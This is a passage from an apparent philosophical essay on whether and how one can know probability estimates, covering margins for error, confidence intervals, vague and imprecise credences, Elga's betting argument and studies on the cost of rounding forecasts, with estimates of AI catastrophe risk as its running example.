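More evidence can also make someone lose knowledge. In *Epistemology Normalized*, Bjorn weighs himself on a second scale, which narrows his range of belief by a factor of √2. Suppose he weighs 175 pounds, the first scale reads 175, and he knows that his weight is between 173 and 177. The second scale then reads 177. His range is now the average, 176, plus or minus 1.4 pounds, or 174.6 to 177.4. On the Stalnaker-style definition, he no longer knows that he weighs at most 177 pounds. On the Williamson-style definition, he loses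 no knowledge, but only because the second scale's future error already limits what he knows after the first weighing. Goodman and Salow admit that this consequence takes some getting used to.

### When "exactly 20 percent" can be known

All these ranges allow the chance to have any value. Suppose instead that the woman has a fair ten-sided die and doesn't know how many of its faces are red. The chance of rolling red must then be a multiple of 10 percent, from 0 to 100. Suppose also that she starts by treating all eleven possibilities as equally probable and uses the same threshold of about 0.954.

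After 100 rolls with 20 reds, the probability that the die has two red faces is about 92 percent, compared with 7 percent for three and 1 percent for one. Since 92 percent is below the threshold, she can believe only that there are two or three. The range from 12 to 28 percent doesn't show that 100 rolls are enough to settle on two, even though it excludes both 10 and 30 percent, because it was calculated as if values between those steps were also possible.

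After 200 rolls of the ten-sided die with 40 reds, the probability that it has two red faces is over 99 percent. If it does have two, she knows the chance of red is exactly 20 percent. With more rolls, the share of reds doesn't even need to be close to the true chance. If 230 of 1,000 rolls are red, the share is 23 percent, which can't be the chance of red on a ten-sided die, but two red faces fit the result far better than three.

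In general, a person can know an exact value if their background knowledge rules out all other values within their margin for error. Even Magoo could know the tree's exact height if he knew that every tree in the area was either 20 or 52 feet tall. More trials help by shrinking the margin until it fits inside the gaps between possible values. If there are no gaps, the margin shrinks but never reaches zero, so no number of trials is enough to know the exact value.

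### Confidence intervals, belief and knowledge

In a 95 percent *confidence interval*, the 95 percent measures how reliable the method is. If many people each ran 100 trials and used the method to calculate a range, about 95 percent of their ranges would contain the true chance. That figure is not necessarily the probability that one person's range contains the true chance, given everything that person knows.

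Suppose the woman rolls the die she picked from her original crate 100 times and gets 28 reds. Two standard deviations on each side give an approximate confidence interval of 19 to 37 percent. But she knows that no die in the crate has a chance of red above 25 percent. Combining the inventory with the rolls, and again using a threshold of about 0.954, she should believe that the chance is between 19 and 25 percent, with 23 the most probable value. Goodman and Salow point out that a range like this matches what Bayesian statisticians call a credible interval, which takes prior information into account.

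The known range also depends on the true chance. Suppose two people pick different dice from the crate and both get 28 reds in 100 rolls. They will have the same confidence interval and the same range of belief, but if one die has a chance of 23 percent and the other 16 percent, they won't have the same knowledge. The person with the 16 percent die can't know that the chance is between 19 and 25 percent, because that is false. All three ranges coincide only in favourable cases, such as when there is no useful prior information and the reading is exactly right.

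### How a false count can lead to knowledge

People often report an estimate as if it were exact. A woman who sees 20 reds in 100 rolls may say that the chance of red is 20 percent when it is 22, and then conclude that red is less likely than not. She seems to know this conclusion, even though she inferred it from a false estimate.

The philosopher Ted Warfield started the current debate about such cases. In a simplified version of his best-known example, someone counts 53 people in a room of 52 and concludes that there are fewer than 100. Warfield regards the conclusion as *knowledge from falsehood*. Luzzi (2019), in *Inferential Knowledge from Falsehood*, defends Warfield's examples against critics. Others reply that the person also believes, correctly, that there are *approximately* 53 people, and that the knowledge comes from this belief.

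Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, reject both accounts. They doubt that people always have the extra approximate belief, or that they rely on it if they do. In their view, the person reasons from two things she knows about her own counting: it gave the result 53, and counts like this are off by at most about five. From these she can conclude that there are fewer than 100 people. If she also believes that there are exactly 53, her conclusion doesn't depend on that false belief, so she has knowledge *despite* a falsehood.

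This explains why the size of the error matters. It also avoids a difficulty for Warfield, who has to say why some false premises lead to knowledge and others only to lucky true beliefs. But it may be too demanding for ordinary people. Hofmann and Kohl accept that someone who doesn't know roughly how accurate her counting is can't know the conclusion this way. A child who counts 53 guests and concludes that 100 biscuits are enough for one each may never have thought about her accuracy, and it seems harsh to deny that she knows there are enough.

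Coarse claims can be false in the same harmless way. Hofmann and Kohl consider someone who judges by eye that a tree is between 90 and 110 inches tall when it is 120. She may still know that it is under 200 inches, but only if she knows some weaker claim, such as that it is between 70 and 130, or knows that such trees never grow to 200. Similarly, a speaker whose "10 to 30 percent" is wrong might still know that the probability is below 60 percent. They would need to know something about how far off their judgments tend to be, or have another good reason for the wider claim.

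### Knowing what might have been wrong

Before the woman rolled her die 100 times, there was a roughly 5 percent chance that her range would miss the true value. That risk doesn't by itself show that she can't know the value is in her range, because if any chance of error ruled out knowledge, people would know hardly anything. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio point out in *Knowledge and Objective Chance* that, according to quantum physics, a marble dropped indoors has a tiny chance of passing through the floor. They still want to allow that someone can know the marble will land on the floor.

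Large numbers make this difficult. Suppose that so many people drop marbles that at least one marble will very probably pass through a floor. Plausibly, anything with a high chance of happening could easily happen. So somebody's belief about where their marble will land could easily be false, and on the safety condition that person doesn't know where it will land. But everyone has the same kind of evidence, so it would be arbitrary to say that only some of them know. If none of them do, whether one person knows where their marble will land depends on how many other people are dropping marbles.

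With ranges from 100 trials, the problem arises much sooner. If 15 people each run 100 trials on a separate die, the probability that at least one range misses the true chance is about 50 percent. With 100 people, it is about 99 percent.

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider three possible solutions. The first is to let a person know something even if their belief is false in a few close cases. People could then know that their lottery tickets will lose, and could know many things separately without being able to know them all together. The second is to judge closeness separately for each person, or even for each belief, so that other people's marbles don't matter. People might again be unable to combine what they know, but Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider this a serious option. The third is to deny that whatever has a high chance could easily happen, which breaks an intuitive link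 between chance and danger.

The 2021 model avoids the problem differently, by making what someone knows depend on the question. Each of the 100 people can know a range for their own die when the question is about that die. When the question is about all 100 dice at once, nobody can know that all the ranges are correct, because this is too improbable. The weakness is that a suitable question can make knowledge too easy. If the woman asks only whether the chance is between 12 and 28 percent, she knows that it is whenever this is true and probable enough, even if the true chance is 27.9 percent. Goodman and Salow concede that some people will object to this, and they say that explaining what determines the question is an urgent problem.

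### Without repeated trials

An AI catastrophe this century would be a single event. Suppose we treat the century as one roll of a weighted die and start by taking every possible value of the chance as equally probable. After a century without a catastrophe, we could conclude only that the chance had been no higher than about 79 percent. That result would also come too late to inform decisions made now.

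The speaker therefore has no share of reds to use as a reading, and can't calculate a standard deviation without a number of trials. Asking the speaker for an estimate 100 times, or asking 100 experts once each, doesn't replace the missing trials, because averaging the answers wouldn't remove an error they all share.

A single reading can still be informative if we know how accurate the instrument is. Bjorn can learn a lot from stepping on a scale once if someone reliable has told him how far off such scales tend to be, or if he has tested his own with standard weights. To test a person's judgment about catastrophe in the same way, we would need similar questions whose true probabilities we already knew. Nobody has these, so the speaker has to estimate their own margin for error as well as the probability. They also can't avoid the margin as the woman did with the ten-sided die, because nothing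 we know restricts the probability of catastrophe to a few widely separated values.

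## Three ways an estimate of 20 percent can be rough

Someone with no trials to count can still say that the probability of catastrophe is "roughly 20 percent". We can make this definite by reading it as a range from 10 to 30 percent, but people say "roughly" for different reasons. They may be speaking loosely, they may think an exact probability exists but not know what it is, or they may think no exact probability exists. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) uses a coin to distinguish vague claims from unspecific ones. "The chance of heads is about 2/3" is vague but specific, while "the chance of heads is definitely between 2/3 and 1" is unspecific but not vague.

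### Speaking loosely and saying "approximately"

If somebody says that a meeting starts at 3:00 and it starts half a minute later, they were close enough. Moss calls this *loose speech*. According to Easwaran, she thinks that we also speak loosely about knowledge. Strictly, a woman knows that Paris is the largest city in Europe only if she has ruled out every possibility in which London is larger. Few people have done that, but we still say they know it if their state of mind is close enough for present purposes. Speakers can use "exactly" or "precisely" to get listeners to allow less slack, but Moss holds that no word gets them to allow more. "Approximately" changes the claim itself, not the slack.

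If the probability is 21 percent, someone who says "20 percent" has said something false but close enough to be acceptable, while someone who says "approximately 20 percent" has said something true. Adding "in fact, it's 21" therefore sounds like a correction after the first statement but not after the second. Since people can only know what is true, the first speaker doesn't strictly know that the probability is 20 percent. We might still say loosely that they do, but they may strictly know only that it falls within a range around 20 percent.

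The linguist Peter Lasersohn describes this slack as a *halo* around what a sentence strictly means. The halo of "20 percent" contains the values whose difference from 20 doesn't matter in the conversation. Adding "exactly" shrinks the halo. Round numbers usually have larger halos, which Manfred Krifka, another linguist, explains by what a listener can infer about the speaker's scale. Suppose every probability is equally likely beforehand, and the listener can't tell whether the speaker rounds to the nearest ten or the nearest one. Someone who rounds to tens says "20" for anything from 15 to 25, while someone who rounds to ones says it only for 19.5 to 20.5. The speaker who rounds to tens is therefore ten times as likely to say "20", so a listener who hears it should suspect the coarser scale, whereas "21" can only come from someone who rounds to ones.

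Paul Égré and his co-authors compare "around" with "between". On their account, "around 20" means within some distance of 20, which the listener has to estimate. Suppose the distance is equally likely to be 5, 10 or 15 points. A value of 22 is within all three distances, but a value of 33 is within only the largest. If the two values were equally likely before, the listener should now think 22 is three times as likely as 33. "Between 5 and 35" gives no reason to think either is more likely. So a speaker who thinks values near 20 are the most likely can convey this with "around", though the listener can't tell which values the speaker has ruled out.

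### Where "roughly" stops

A probability of 21 percent is roughly 20 percent, but 80 percent is not. Getting from 21 to 80 takes 590 steps of a tenth of a point, and no single step seems able to turn a value that is roughly 20 into one that isn't. At least one step must do so, unless some values in between are neither clearly roughly 20 nor clearly not.

Williamson thinks one step does make the difference, because a vague word has a sharp boundary, although nobody can know where it is. The meaning of "roughly" depends on how people use the word, and they could easily have used it slightly differently. Suppose that, in some conversation, "roughly 20" applies to numbers up to exactly 28.3. Someone who guesses that boundary is right, but if usage had been slightly different, the boundary would have been 28.2 and the same guess would have been wrong. The guess therefore isn't knowledge, for the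 same reason that a correct guess about the height of a tree isn't.

Other philosophers deny that there is a hidden boundary. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, describes the best-known alternative, *supervaluationism*. On this view, a vague word can be made exact in several allowable ways, called sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them, definitely false if false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

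On Williamson's view, the vagueness of "roughly" makes the speaker's claim harder to know. With a margin of 5 points, the speaker knows that the probability is between 10 and 30 percent if the true value is between 15 and 25. If the speaker instead says "roughly 20 percent", the phrase might cover 10 to 30 but could easily have covered only 13 to 27. If the word's meaning and the probability could both easily have differed at once, the claim is safe only when the true value is between 18 and 22. Stating the limits removes the uncertainty about the word's meaning, which is a reason to prefer "10 to 30 percent" to "roughly 20".

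### An exact value that the speaker can't identify

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, uses an example like your probability that it will rain in London at midday on a New Year's Day several years from now, and asks whether it is 0.424 or 0.425. Most people could state a number if pressed, but it would be arbitrary, and they wouldn't know that it was their probability. Some might choose 0.5 because it is halfway between 0 and 1. But their probability that it will rain at both 11:50 and midday is presumably lower, and they can't use the midpoint to work out how much lower.

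One explanation is that each person has an exact credence but can't tell what it is. In that case, something would have to make the credence exact. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's credence as the rate at which they would bet. But Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, points out that people don't always bet at the same rate, and that philosophers now treat betting as only one aspect of having a credence. Mahtani lists other things that could make a credence exact, such as a state of the brain or some average of all the bets a person would make.

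If there is an exact credence, Williamson's argument applies to it as it does to a tree's height. Suppose a woman's credence in rain tomorrow is exactly 0.2. She would gladly pay 14 pence for a ticket that pays one pound if it rains, and refuse to pay 26, but she wavers over prices in between. She may know from this that her credence is between 0.14 and 0.26, without knowing that it is 0.2. An exact evidential probability can be just as hard to identify.

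This kind of roughness comes from the limits of the person making the estimate, so it would shrink if they became better at judging. Someone with perfect insight into their own mind and evidence could replace "roughly 20 percent" with an exact number.

### When there may be no exact value

Some philosophers think that even perfect insight wouldn't always produce a precise probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, presents their case before arguing against it. If a biased coin has landed heads on 83 percent of thousands of tosses, your credence in heads on the next toss should be very close to 83 percent. The right credence can be clear even when you have little evidence, as with whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, where it should be close to 50 percent. But suppose a stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live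 jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. These philosophers think that your evidence doesn't determine a precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

One possible answer is that no exact credence is right. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, argues that people should respond to incomplete or ambiguous evidence by refraining from exact probabilities. Even with unlimited computing power, you could have no good reason to choose 0.54 over 0.18, so his objection isn't only that exact credences are psychologically unrealistic. On this view, your credence should be imprecise, covering a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

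Clifton makes the same case with a weather forecast in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*. You ask a friend how likely it is to rain tomorrow, and after a moment's thought the friend says 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly. Clifton concludes that they already accept some imprecision, so the only question left is how much there should be in a particular case.

But the example gives little reason to prefer imprecise credences to the other two explanations of roughness, because the forecast is silly on all three. One reader replied to Clifton that 0.5 is also a single exact number, and that the long forecast sounds silly because its extra digits suggest that they matter and that the friend's opinion is very stable. Krifka's point about scales supports this reply, since only someone who claimed to judge in hundred-millionths would give such an answer. The friend could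 also have an exact credence but be unable to know its eighth digit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a better test, from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Let *r*, *b* and *y* be a person's credences in the three colours. If they prefer the bet they think is more likely to win, the first choice implies that *r* is greater than *b*. The second implies that *b* + *y* is greater than *r* + *y*, and therefore that *b* is greater than *r*, so no exact credences fit both choices.

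Katie Steele argues that if these people had exact credences that they merely couldn't identify, some set of exact numbers would make sense of their choices, and none does. Imprecise credences could. People might have a credence of 1/3 in red and a credence ranging from 0 to 2/3 in blue, and prefer to bet where they know the odds. But there are other possible explanations. For example, people may suspect that anyone who offers them a bet has an advantage, such as the power to rig the urn.

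### A pair of bets against imprecise credences

Elga argues that perfectly rational people always have exact credences, because there is no good account of how anyone with imprecise ones should act. Suppose a woman watching the stranger has a credence from 0.1 to 0.3 that the next object will be toothpaste. She cares only about money and values every dollar equally. A bookmaker tells her that he will offer her two bets, one immediately after the other, and she knows that she won't learn anything or change her mind in between. (Elga's own bets have different stakes, to suit a range from 10 to 80 percent.)

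- Bet A: she loses $75 if the object is toothpaste and wins $25 if it isn't.
- Bet B: she wins $85 if the object is toothpaste and loses $15 if it isn't.

For an exact credence *x*, bet A is worth 25 − 100*x* dollars on average, and bet B is worth 100*x* − 15.

| Credence in toothpaste | Average value of bet A | Average value of bet B | Both bets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +$15 | −$5 | +$10 |
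| 0.2 | +$5 | +$5 | +$10 |
| 0.3 | −$5 | +$15 | +$10 |

If she takes both bets, she gains $10 whatever comes out of the bag, so it would be foolish to reject both. Nobody with an exact credence would reject both, because bet A is worth taking at any credence below 0.25 and bet B at any credence above 0.15. One natural rule for the woman is that a choice is permissible if it is best according to at least one probability in her range. Rejecting bet A is best at 0.3, and rejecting bet B is best at 0.1, so under this rule she may reject both.

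Elga considers several ways to avoid this result. The bettor could act as if her credence were 0.2, the midpoint of her range. But then she should pay at most $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the object is toothpaste, and it is odd for her evidence to support an exact price but not an exact credence. Another proposal is that rejecting bet A narrows her credence to between 0.25 and 0.3, so that she then has to accept bet B. Elga replies that people shouldn't change their opinions without new evidence, just as putting on a raincoat shouldn't make you more confident of rain.

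She could also plan to accept bet B if she rejects bet A, or she could judge the two choices as a sequence. On either proposal, whether she may reject bet B depends on whether she has already rejected bet A. Elga objects that the money at stake in bet B is the same either way, and she cares only about money.

### Replies to the bets

Under one rule that Elga first thought his argument excluded, a person chooses the option whose worst average value across their range is highest. If the woman has already taken bet A, then taking bet B guarantees her $10, while rejecting it leaves her with a worst value of −$5, so she takes it. If she has rejected bet A, then bet B has a worst value of −$5, compared with $0 for doing nothing, so she rejects it. Because she can foresee this when she decides about bet A, she is choosing between both bets and neither, and she takes both.

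Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not refute this rule. He also points to the rule's drawbacks, including that it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

Mahtani's more general objection is that this reply requires the woman to predict her own choices. In ordinary cases where credences seem imprecise, people can't do this. Someone who wavers over a bet and takes it on a whim could easily have refused it with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani compares this to guessing whether a jar contains at least 150 sweets, where the judgment can also vary while the fact stays the same, and connects it with Williamson's margins for error.

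Mahtani argues that Elga's position also has a problem. If exact credences guarantee stable betting, then almost everybody is irrational, because almost everybody wavers over a range of bets. If they don't, then they don't explain why sensible people would never reject both bets.

Roberts replies to Elga by treating imprecise credences as vague ones. Each probability function in the set is an allowable sharpening of the phrase "her credences". If the woman rejects both bets, at least one of her refusals was a mistake on every sharpening. At 0.1 the mistake was rejecting bet A, and at 0.3 it was rejecting bet B. So she has definitely made a mistake, although it is indefinite which refusal it was. After she rejects bet A, she isn't definitely required to accept bet B, since at 0.1 accepting it would be a second mistake. What is rational for her to do about bet B is the same as if she had never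 heard of bet A, so Elga's objection about sequences doesn't apply. The drawback is that it is sometimes indefinite what rationality requires.

This seems the most promising of the replies, because it explains what is wrong with rejecting both bets without assuming that the woman can predict her choices. But even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't determine which exact credence anyone should have. He says that the same evidence might permit several. A speaker convinced by Elga would still have to find out their exact credence, and might be able to say only that it was roughly 0.2.

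### Exact endpoints

A set of probabilities from 0.1 to 0.3 avoids a single exact value but still needs exact endpoints. Rinard (2017), in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, argues that these are just as arbitrary. For example, it seems wrong to assign an exact credence to finding a four-leaf clover tomorrow, but it seems equally wrong to say that your credence has an upper end of exactly 0.0001 rather than 0.00009 or 0.000121.

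Rinard compares the clover with biased coins. You are certainly more confident that a coin with a 70 percent chance of heads will land heads than that you will find the clover, but not if the coin has no chance of landing heads. As the coin's chance of heads falls from 70 percent to zero, there seems to be no exact point at which you definitely stop being more confident of heads, yet a set with an exact upper end implies that there is one.

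Even if the end itself has borderline cases, those have borderline cases of their own, and so on without limit, a sharp line remains between values that are borderline at some level and values that are borderline at none. Rinard concludes that avoiding such lines means giving up on any description of a person's confidence that is both completely accurate and as specific as possible. Partial descriptions can still be accurate. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, instead combines the exact and imprecise models into one, because he thinks each captures a different aspect of a vague credence.

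The exactness problem therefore does come back, but a coarse estimate can allow for it. Suppose the probabilities in the speaker's set run from 0.15 to 0.28, and the speaker can locate each end only to within 0.02. For all they know, the set runs from 0.13 to 0.30, but they can still know that all of it lies between 0.1 and 0.3. If they could locate the ends only to within 0.03, they couldn't know this, because the upper end might be 0.31. If the ends are blurred, and not just hard to locate, the estimate has to extend past the blur as well.

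### Having a credence of 0.2 without believing that the probability is 0.2

Titelbaum gives some reasons to doubt that having a credence of 0.2 in a claim is just believing that its probability is 0.2. It is hard to find one concept of probability that fits every claim about which people have credences, and children seem to be more or less confident of things before they have any concept of probability. If a credence were just a belief about probability, anyone who knew the probability would know it through their credence.

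The *Inscrutable Evidence Argument* gives a more direct reason. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) develops an example from Jason Konek. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of the enormous prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3. She knows that the last digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't worked out which. Her credence that the package has arrived is 0.5. But she knows that her evidence settles the question, because the digit follows from the definition of the number. So she believes that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1, not 0.5.

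Amy could have worked out the answer. The last digits of the powers of two repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, and 82,589,933 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The power therefore ends in 2, the prime ends in 1, and the package has arrived. The evidential probability of its arrival was 1 all along, even if a calculation Amy hasn't done can't be part of her evidence. In standard probability theory, whatever couldn't have been false has a probability of 1, so a measure of support that gave her 0.5 would have to break the usual rules.

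Lennertz thinks the argument shows only that some credences aren't *beliefs* about probability. Amy may *accept* that the probability is 50 percent, meaning that she relies on this figure for a particular purpose without thinking it true. Similarly, people use Newton's laws to predict where a water balloon will land, although they know the laws aren't strictly correct. In another of Lennertz's examples, a diner keeps getting either $45 or $55 when she calculates a tip. With time running out on her parking meter, she settles on $50, though she believes this is the wrong amount.

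Lennertz leaves open whether accepting a probability counts as having a credence. If it does, a credence can be a thought about probability without being a belief. If it doesn't, Amy only acts as if she had a credence of 0.5. That seems hard to accept, since nothing about her state of mind looks unusual. In either case, the evidential probability isn't 50 percent, so she doesn't know that it is.

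Adding "roughly" doesn't help someone in Amy's position. Suppose they have read a long, technical argument that AI will escape human control, and can't tell whether it is valid. If it is valid, their evidence supports catastrophe to degree 0.9, and if it isn't, to degree 0.025. They are 20 percent confident that it is valid, so their credence in catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025, or 0.2. That may be a reasonable number to act on. But they know that their evidence supports catastrophe to degree 0.9 or 0.025, and neither is close to 0.2. So if they say that their evidence makes catastrophe "roughly 20 percent" likely, they are saying something they know is false.

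### "Roughly 20 percent" on each reading

A doctor who has calculated that a patient's probability of having a disease is 20.6 percent may say "roughly 20 percent" to avoid the decimal. Only the wording is rough, because the doctor knows both the exact value and the coarser claim. But someone who has merely guessed 20 percent doesn't gain any knowledge by adding "roughly".

If the evidential probability of catastrophe is exactly 17 percent, a speaker with a margin for error of 5 points can know that it is between 10 and 30 percent but does not know the exact value.

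If the speaker instead has an imprecise credence that runs from 0.15 to 0.28, there is no exact value for them to miss. They can know that this range lies between 0.1 and 0.3 if they can locate its ends well enough. But that is knowledge about their own state of mind. For "between 10 and 30 percent" to be knowledge about the evidence, the evidence would have to support catastrophe to a range of degrees within those limits, and the speaker's judgment of that range would have to be safe.

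The difference matters when a decision depends on a value inside the range. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the probability of catastrophe is above 18 percent. If the probability is exactly 17 percent, the precaution isn't worth taking, and a better judge of the same evidence might be able to tell, even though the speaker can't. If the evidence supports only a range from 15 to 28 percent, even the best judge would need new evidence to settle the question, because some probabilities in the range favour the precaution and others don't.

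## What rounding forecasts shows about their precision

Someone who can judge a probability only to within 5 points can't know whether it is 20 or 21 percent. Their exact percentages may still be more accurate than forecasts rounded to the nearest ten or replaced with a word like "unlikely". We can test this by taking many forecasts made in exact percentages and rounding them after the outcomes are known. If the last digits were only noise, the rounded forecasts should be at least as accurate as the originals.

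Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people answered 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Each year the project named its most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters".

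The rounding imitated the way intelligence analysts write. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, US military chiefs privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30 percent, but told President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean favourable odds. Phrases such as "we assess" convey only that a claim is more likely true than false, so they divide the probability scale into two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three bins. Official word lists that run from "remote" to "almost certain" make seven. The bins are equally wide in one list and narrower at the ends in another, from 2015.

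Friedman and his co-authors replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. A forecast of 20 percent becomes 21.4 with seven equal bins, 16.7 with three, and 25 with two.

### How much accuracy the forecasters lost

They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If events of some kind happen with frequency *q*, and a forecaster always gives them probability *p*, the average score is

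*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first part is unavoidable for anyone who can't tell these events apart. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong number.

Forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the analysis treats each question, not each forecast, as one observation. The table gives the average percentage by which rounding worsened the scores, with the median in brackets.

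| Rounded to | Everyone | Untrained, working alone | Trained, working in teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bins | 31.4 (22.1) | 15.0 (9.9) | 48.6 (30.1) | 562.0 (141.7) |
| Three bins | 11.8 (7.3) | 5.9 (3.6) | 17.8 (11.0) | 236.1 (54.7) |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9 (1.2) | 0.5 (0.2) | 3.3 (2.4) | 40.4 (10.2) |
| Seven bins, 2015 list | 0.7 (0.9) | 0.5 (0.6) | 0.8 (0.9) | 6.1 (1.7) |
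| *Average score before rounding* | 0.153 | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.093 |

Rounding to seven bins worsened ordinary forecasters' scores very slightly but fairly consistently. In *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier draft with 288 questions, rounding to the 2015 list worsened the scores on 72 percent of the questions. Superforecasters lost far more accuracy under every rounding scheme.

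Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding no longer caused a statistically detectable loss of accuracy for each person. The average was 11.3 bins (each about 9 percentage points wide) for superforecasters and fewer than four for other forecasters of average accuracy. These figures are minimums because a small loss is hard to detect in one person's record. Working in a team and an hour of training each increased the number of useful bins, but education and skill with numbers made no detectable difference once the analysis allowed for accuracy.

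The experiment provides little evidence about single percentage points, because about half of the original forecasts were already multiples of ten and another quarter were multiples of five. People may round their own forecasts when they are unsure. *Rounding Up* (McMahon, Petersen and Rholes, 2026) used over 17,000 inflation forecasts, with rewards for accuracy, to show that people round more when the situation is more complex, and especially when it seems more complex to them. A speaker's "20 percent" may therefore already be a coarse estimate.

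### Where the cost comes from

Let *p* be a forecast, *o* the outcome (1 or 0), and *e* the amount that rounding adds to the forecast. Rounding changes the squared error by

(*p* + *e* − *o*)² − (*p* − *o*)² = *e*² + 2*e*(*p* − *o*).

If the rounding error *e* is unrelated to the forecast's own error, *p* − *o*, the last term averages zero over many forecasts. Rounding then worsens the average score by the average of *e*². When forecasts are spread evenly over a bin of width *w*, *e* is equally likely to be anything from −*w*/2 to *w*/2, and its average square is *w*²/12. For ten-point bins this is 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008, roughly half a percent of the average score of 0.153.

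The same formula predicts losses of about 1 percent for seven equal bins, 6 percent for three and 14 percent for two. The median losses for all forecasters were 1.2, 7.3 and 22.1 percent. The formula probably underestimates the loss for wide bins because real forecasts aren't spread evenly. Nearly a fifth were exactly 0 or 100 percent. If a superforecaster gives an event a 2 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding to two bins changes the forecast to 25 percent and the error to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as large.

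Much depends on the assumption that the two errors are unrelated. Suppose a forecaster says 17 percent for half of a set of questions and 23 percent for the other half, and both are rounded to 20. If the events happen 17 and 23 percent of the time, rounding adds 0.03², or 0.0009, to the average score. But if both kinds of event happen 20 percent of the time, the difference between the forecasts carries no information, and rounding lowers, and so improves, the score by 0.0009. The two effects cancel if the events happen 18.5 and 21.5 percent of the time, which is half as far apart as the forecasts. So if the midpoint is about right and rounding still makes the forecasts worse, the frequencies must differ by at least half as much as the forecasts.

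### Forecasts near 0 and 100 percent

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities, but a *logarithmic score* does distinguish between them. It penalizes a forecaster by −ln(*x*), where *x* is the probability they gave to what happened. The next table shows how much rounding increases the average penalty for forecasts that exactly matched the frequency of the events.

| Rounding | Added to the squared error | Added to the logarithmic penalty |
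|---|---|---|
| 21 percent to 20 percent | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 percent to 1 percent | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1 percent to 0 | 0.000001 | infinite |

On the squared scale, the penalty for changing 0.1 percent to 1 percent is slightly smaller than the penalty for changing 21 percent to 20 percent. On the logarithmic scale, it is about 20 times as large as the penalty for changing 21 percent to 20 percent, because the change makes the event look ten times as likely as it is. Rounding 0.1 percent to 0 adds almost no penalty on the squared scale, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite if the event happens.

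The effect of rounding extreme forecasts depended on the forecasters' skill. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts in the lowest of seven equal bins, superforecasters' median Brier score worsened by 32 percent and their median logarithmic score by 55 percent. For forecasters as a whole, the median scores improved by 0.5 percent and 7.5 percent. Rounding moved these forecasts to about 7 percent, so it helped people who had been too sure that something wouldn't happen. Rounding forecasts around 50 percent worsened both groups' scores by between 1 and 2 percent on average.

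Even superforecasters' results don't show that anyone can tell a probability of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent. The lowest bin covers everything up to 14 percent, so a loss from rounding might come entirely from treating 1 percent and 10 percent as the same forecast. The logarithmic analysis also replaced every forecast of 0 with 1 percent, to avoid infinite penalties.

### Digits that nobody could know to be right

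Suppose that when a forecaster says 23 percent, the true value is equally likely to be anything from 18 to 28 percent. Over many such forecasts, the events will happen about 23 percent of the time, so rounding each forecast to 20 will add 0.0009 to her average score, even though she can't tell in any single case that the true value isn't 20. Rounding adds a further error to those already in her estimates, without removing any of them.

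In a single case, the rounded number may well be closer to the true value. This happens whenever the true value is below 21.5 percent, which is 35 percent of the time. The forecaster can't tell which cases these are, so she does best to keep the digit every time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone knows an exact probability. Although nobody knows one, that is no reason to round the forecast.

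Rounding to a bin also differs from allowing for a margin for error. If a forecaster estimates 23 percent with a margin for error of five points, she may know that the true value is between 18 and 28. Her forecast falls in the ten-point bin from 15 to 25, but she doesn't know that the true value is in that bin, because it could be 28. Bin edges are fixed, while a range she could know has to cover the margin on both sides of her estimate. She loses nothing by stating both the number and the range, for example "23 percent, give or take 5".

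A small loss from rounding can also grow when somebody uses the forecast in a longer calculation. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2023) gives the example of estimating the value of famine prevention in South Sudan. If the risk of famine is 12 percent and the analyst rounds it to 10, every later result proportional to that risk is a sixth too low. The essay recommends keeping the digits and separately stating the estimate's *resilience*, or how little it would be likely to change with more information. It also denies that extra digits are worthless when they come from a mediocre forecaster. The 2018 results support this for most of the scale, but not for ordinary forecasters' most extreme numbers.

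### Calibration and single cases

A forecaster is *calibrated* at 20 percent if the events to which they give that probability happen about 20 percent of the time. Calibration describes the whole set of forecasts, so the events need not each have a 20 percent chance. If half of them have a 5 percent chance and the other half 35 percent, the forecaster is still calibrated but wrong about the chance of every event. Someone who could tell the two halves apart would have a better Brier score, 0.1375 instead of 0.16.

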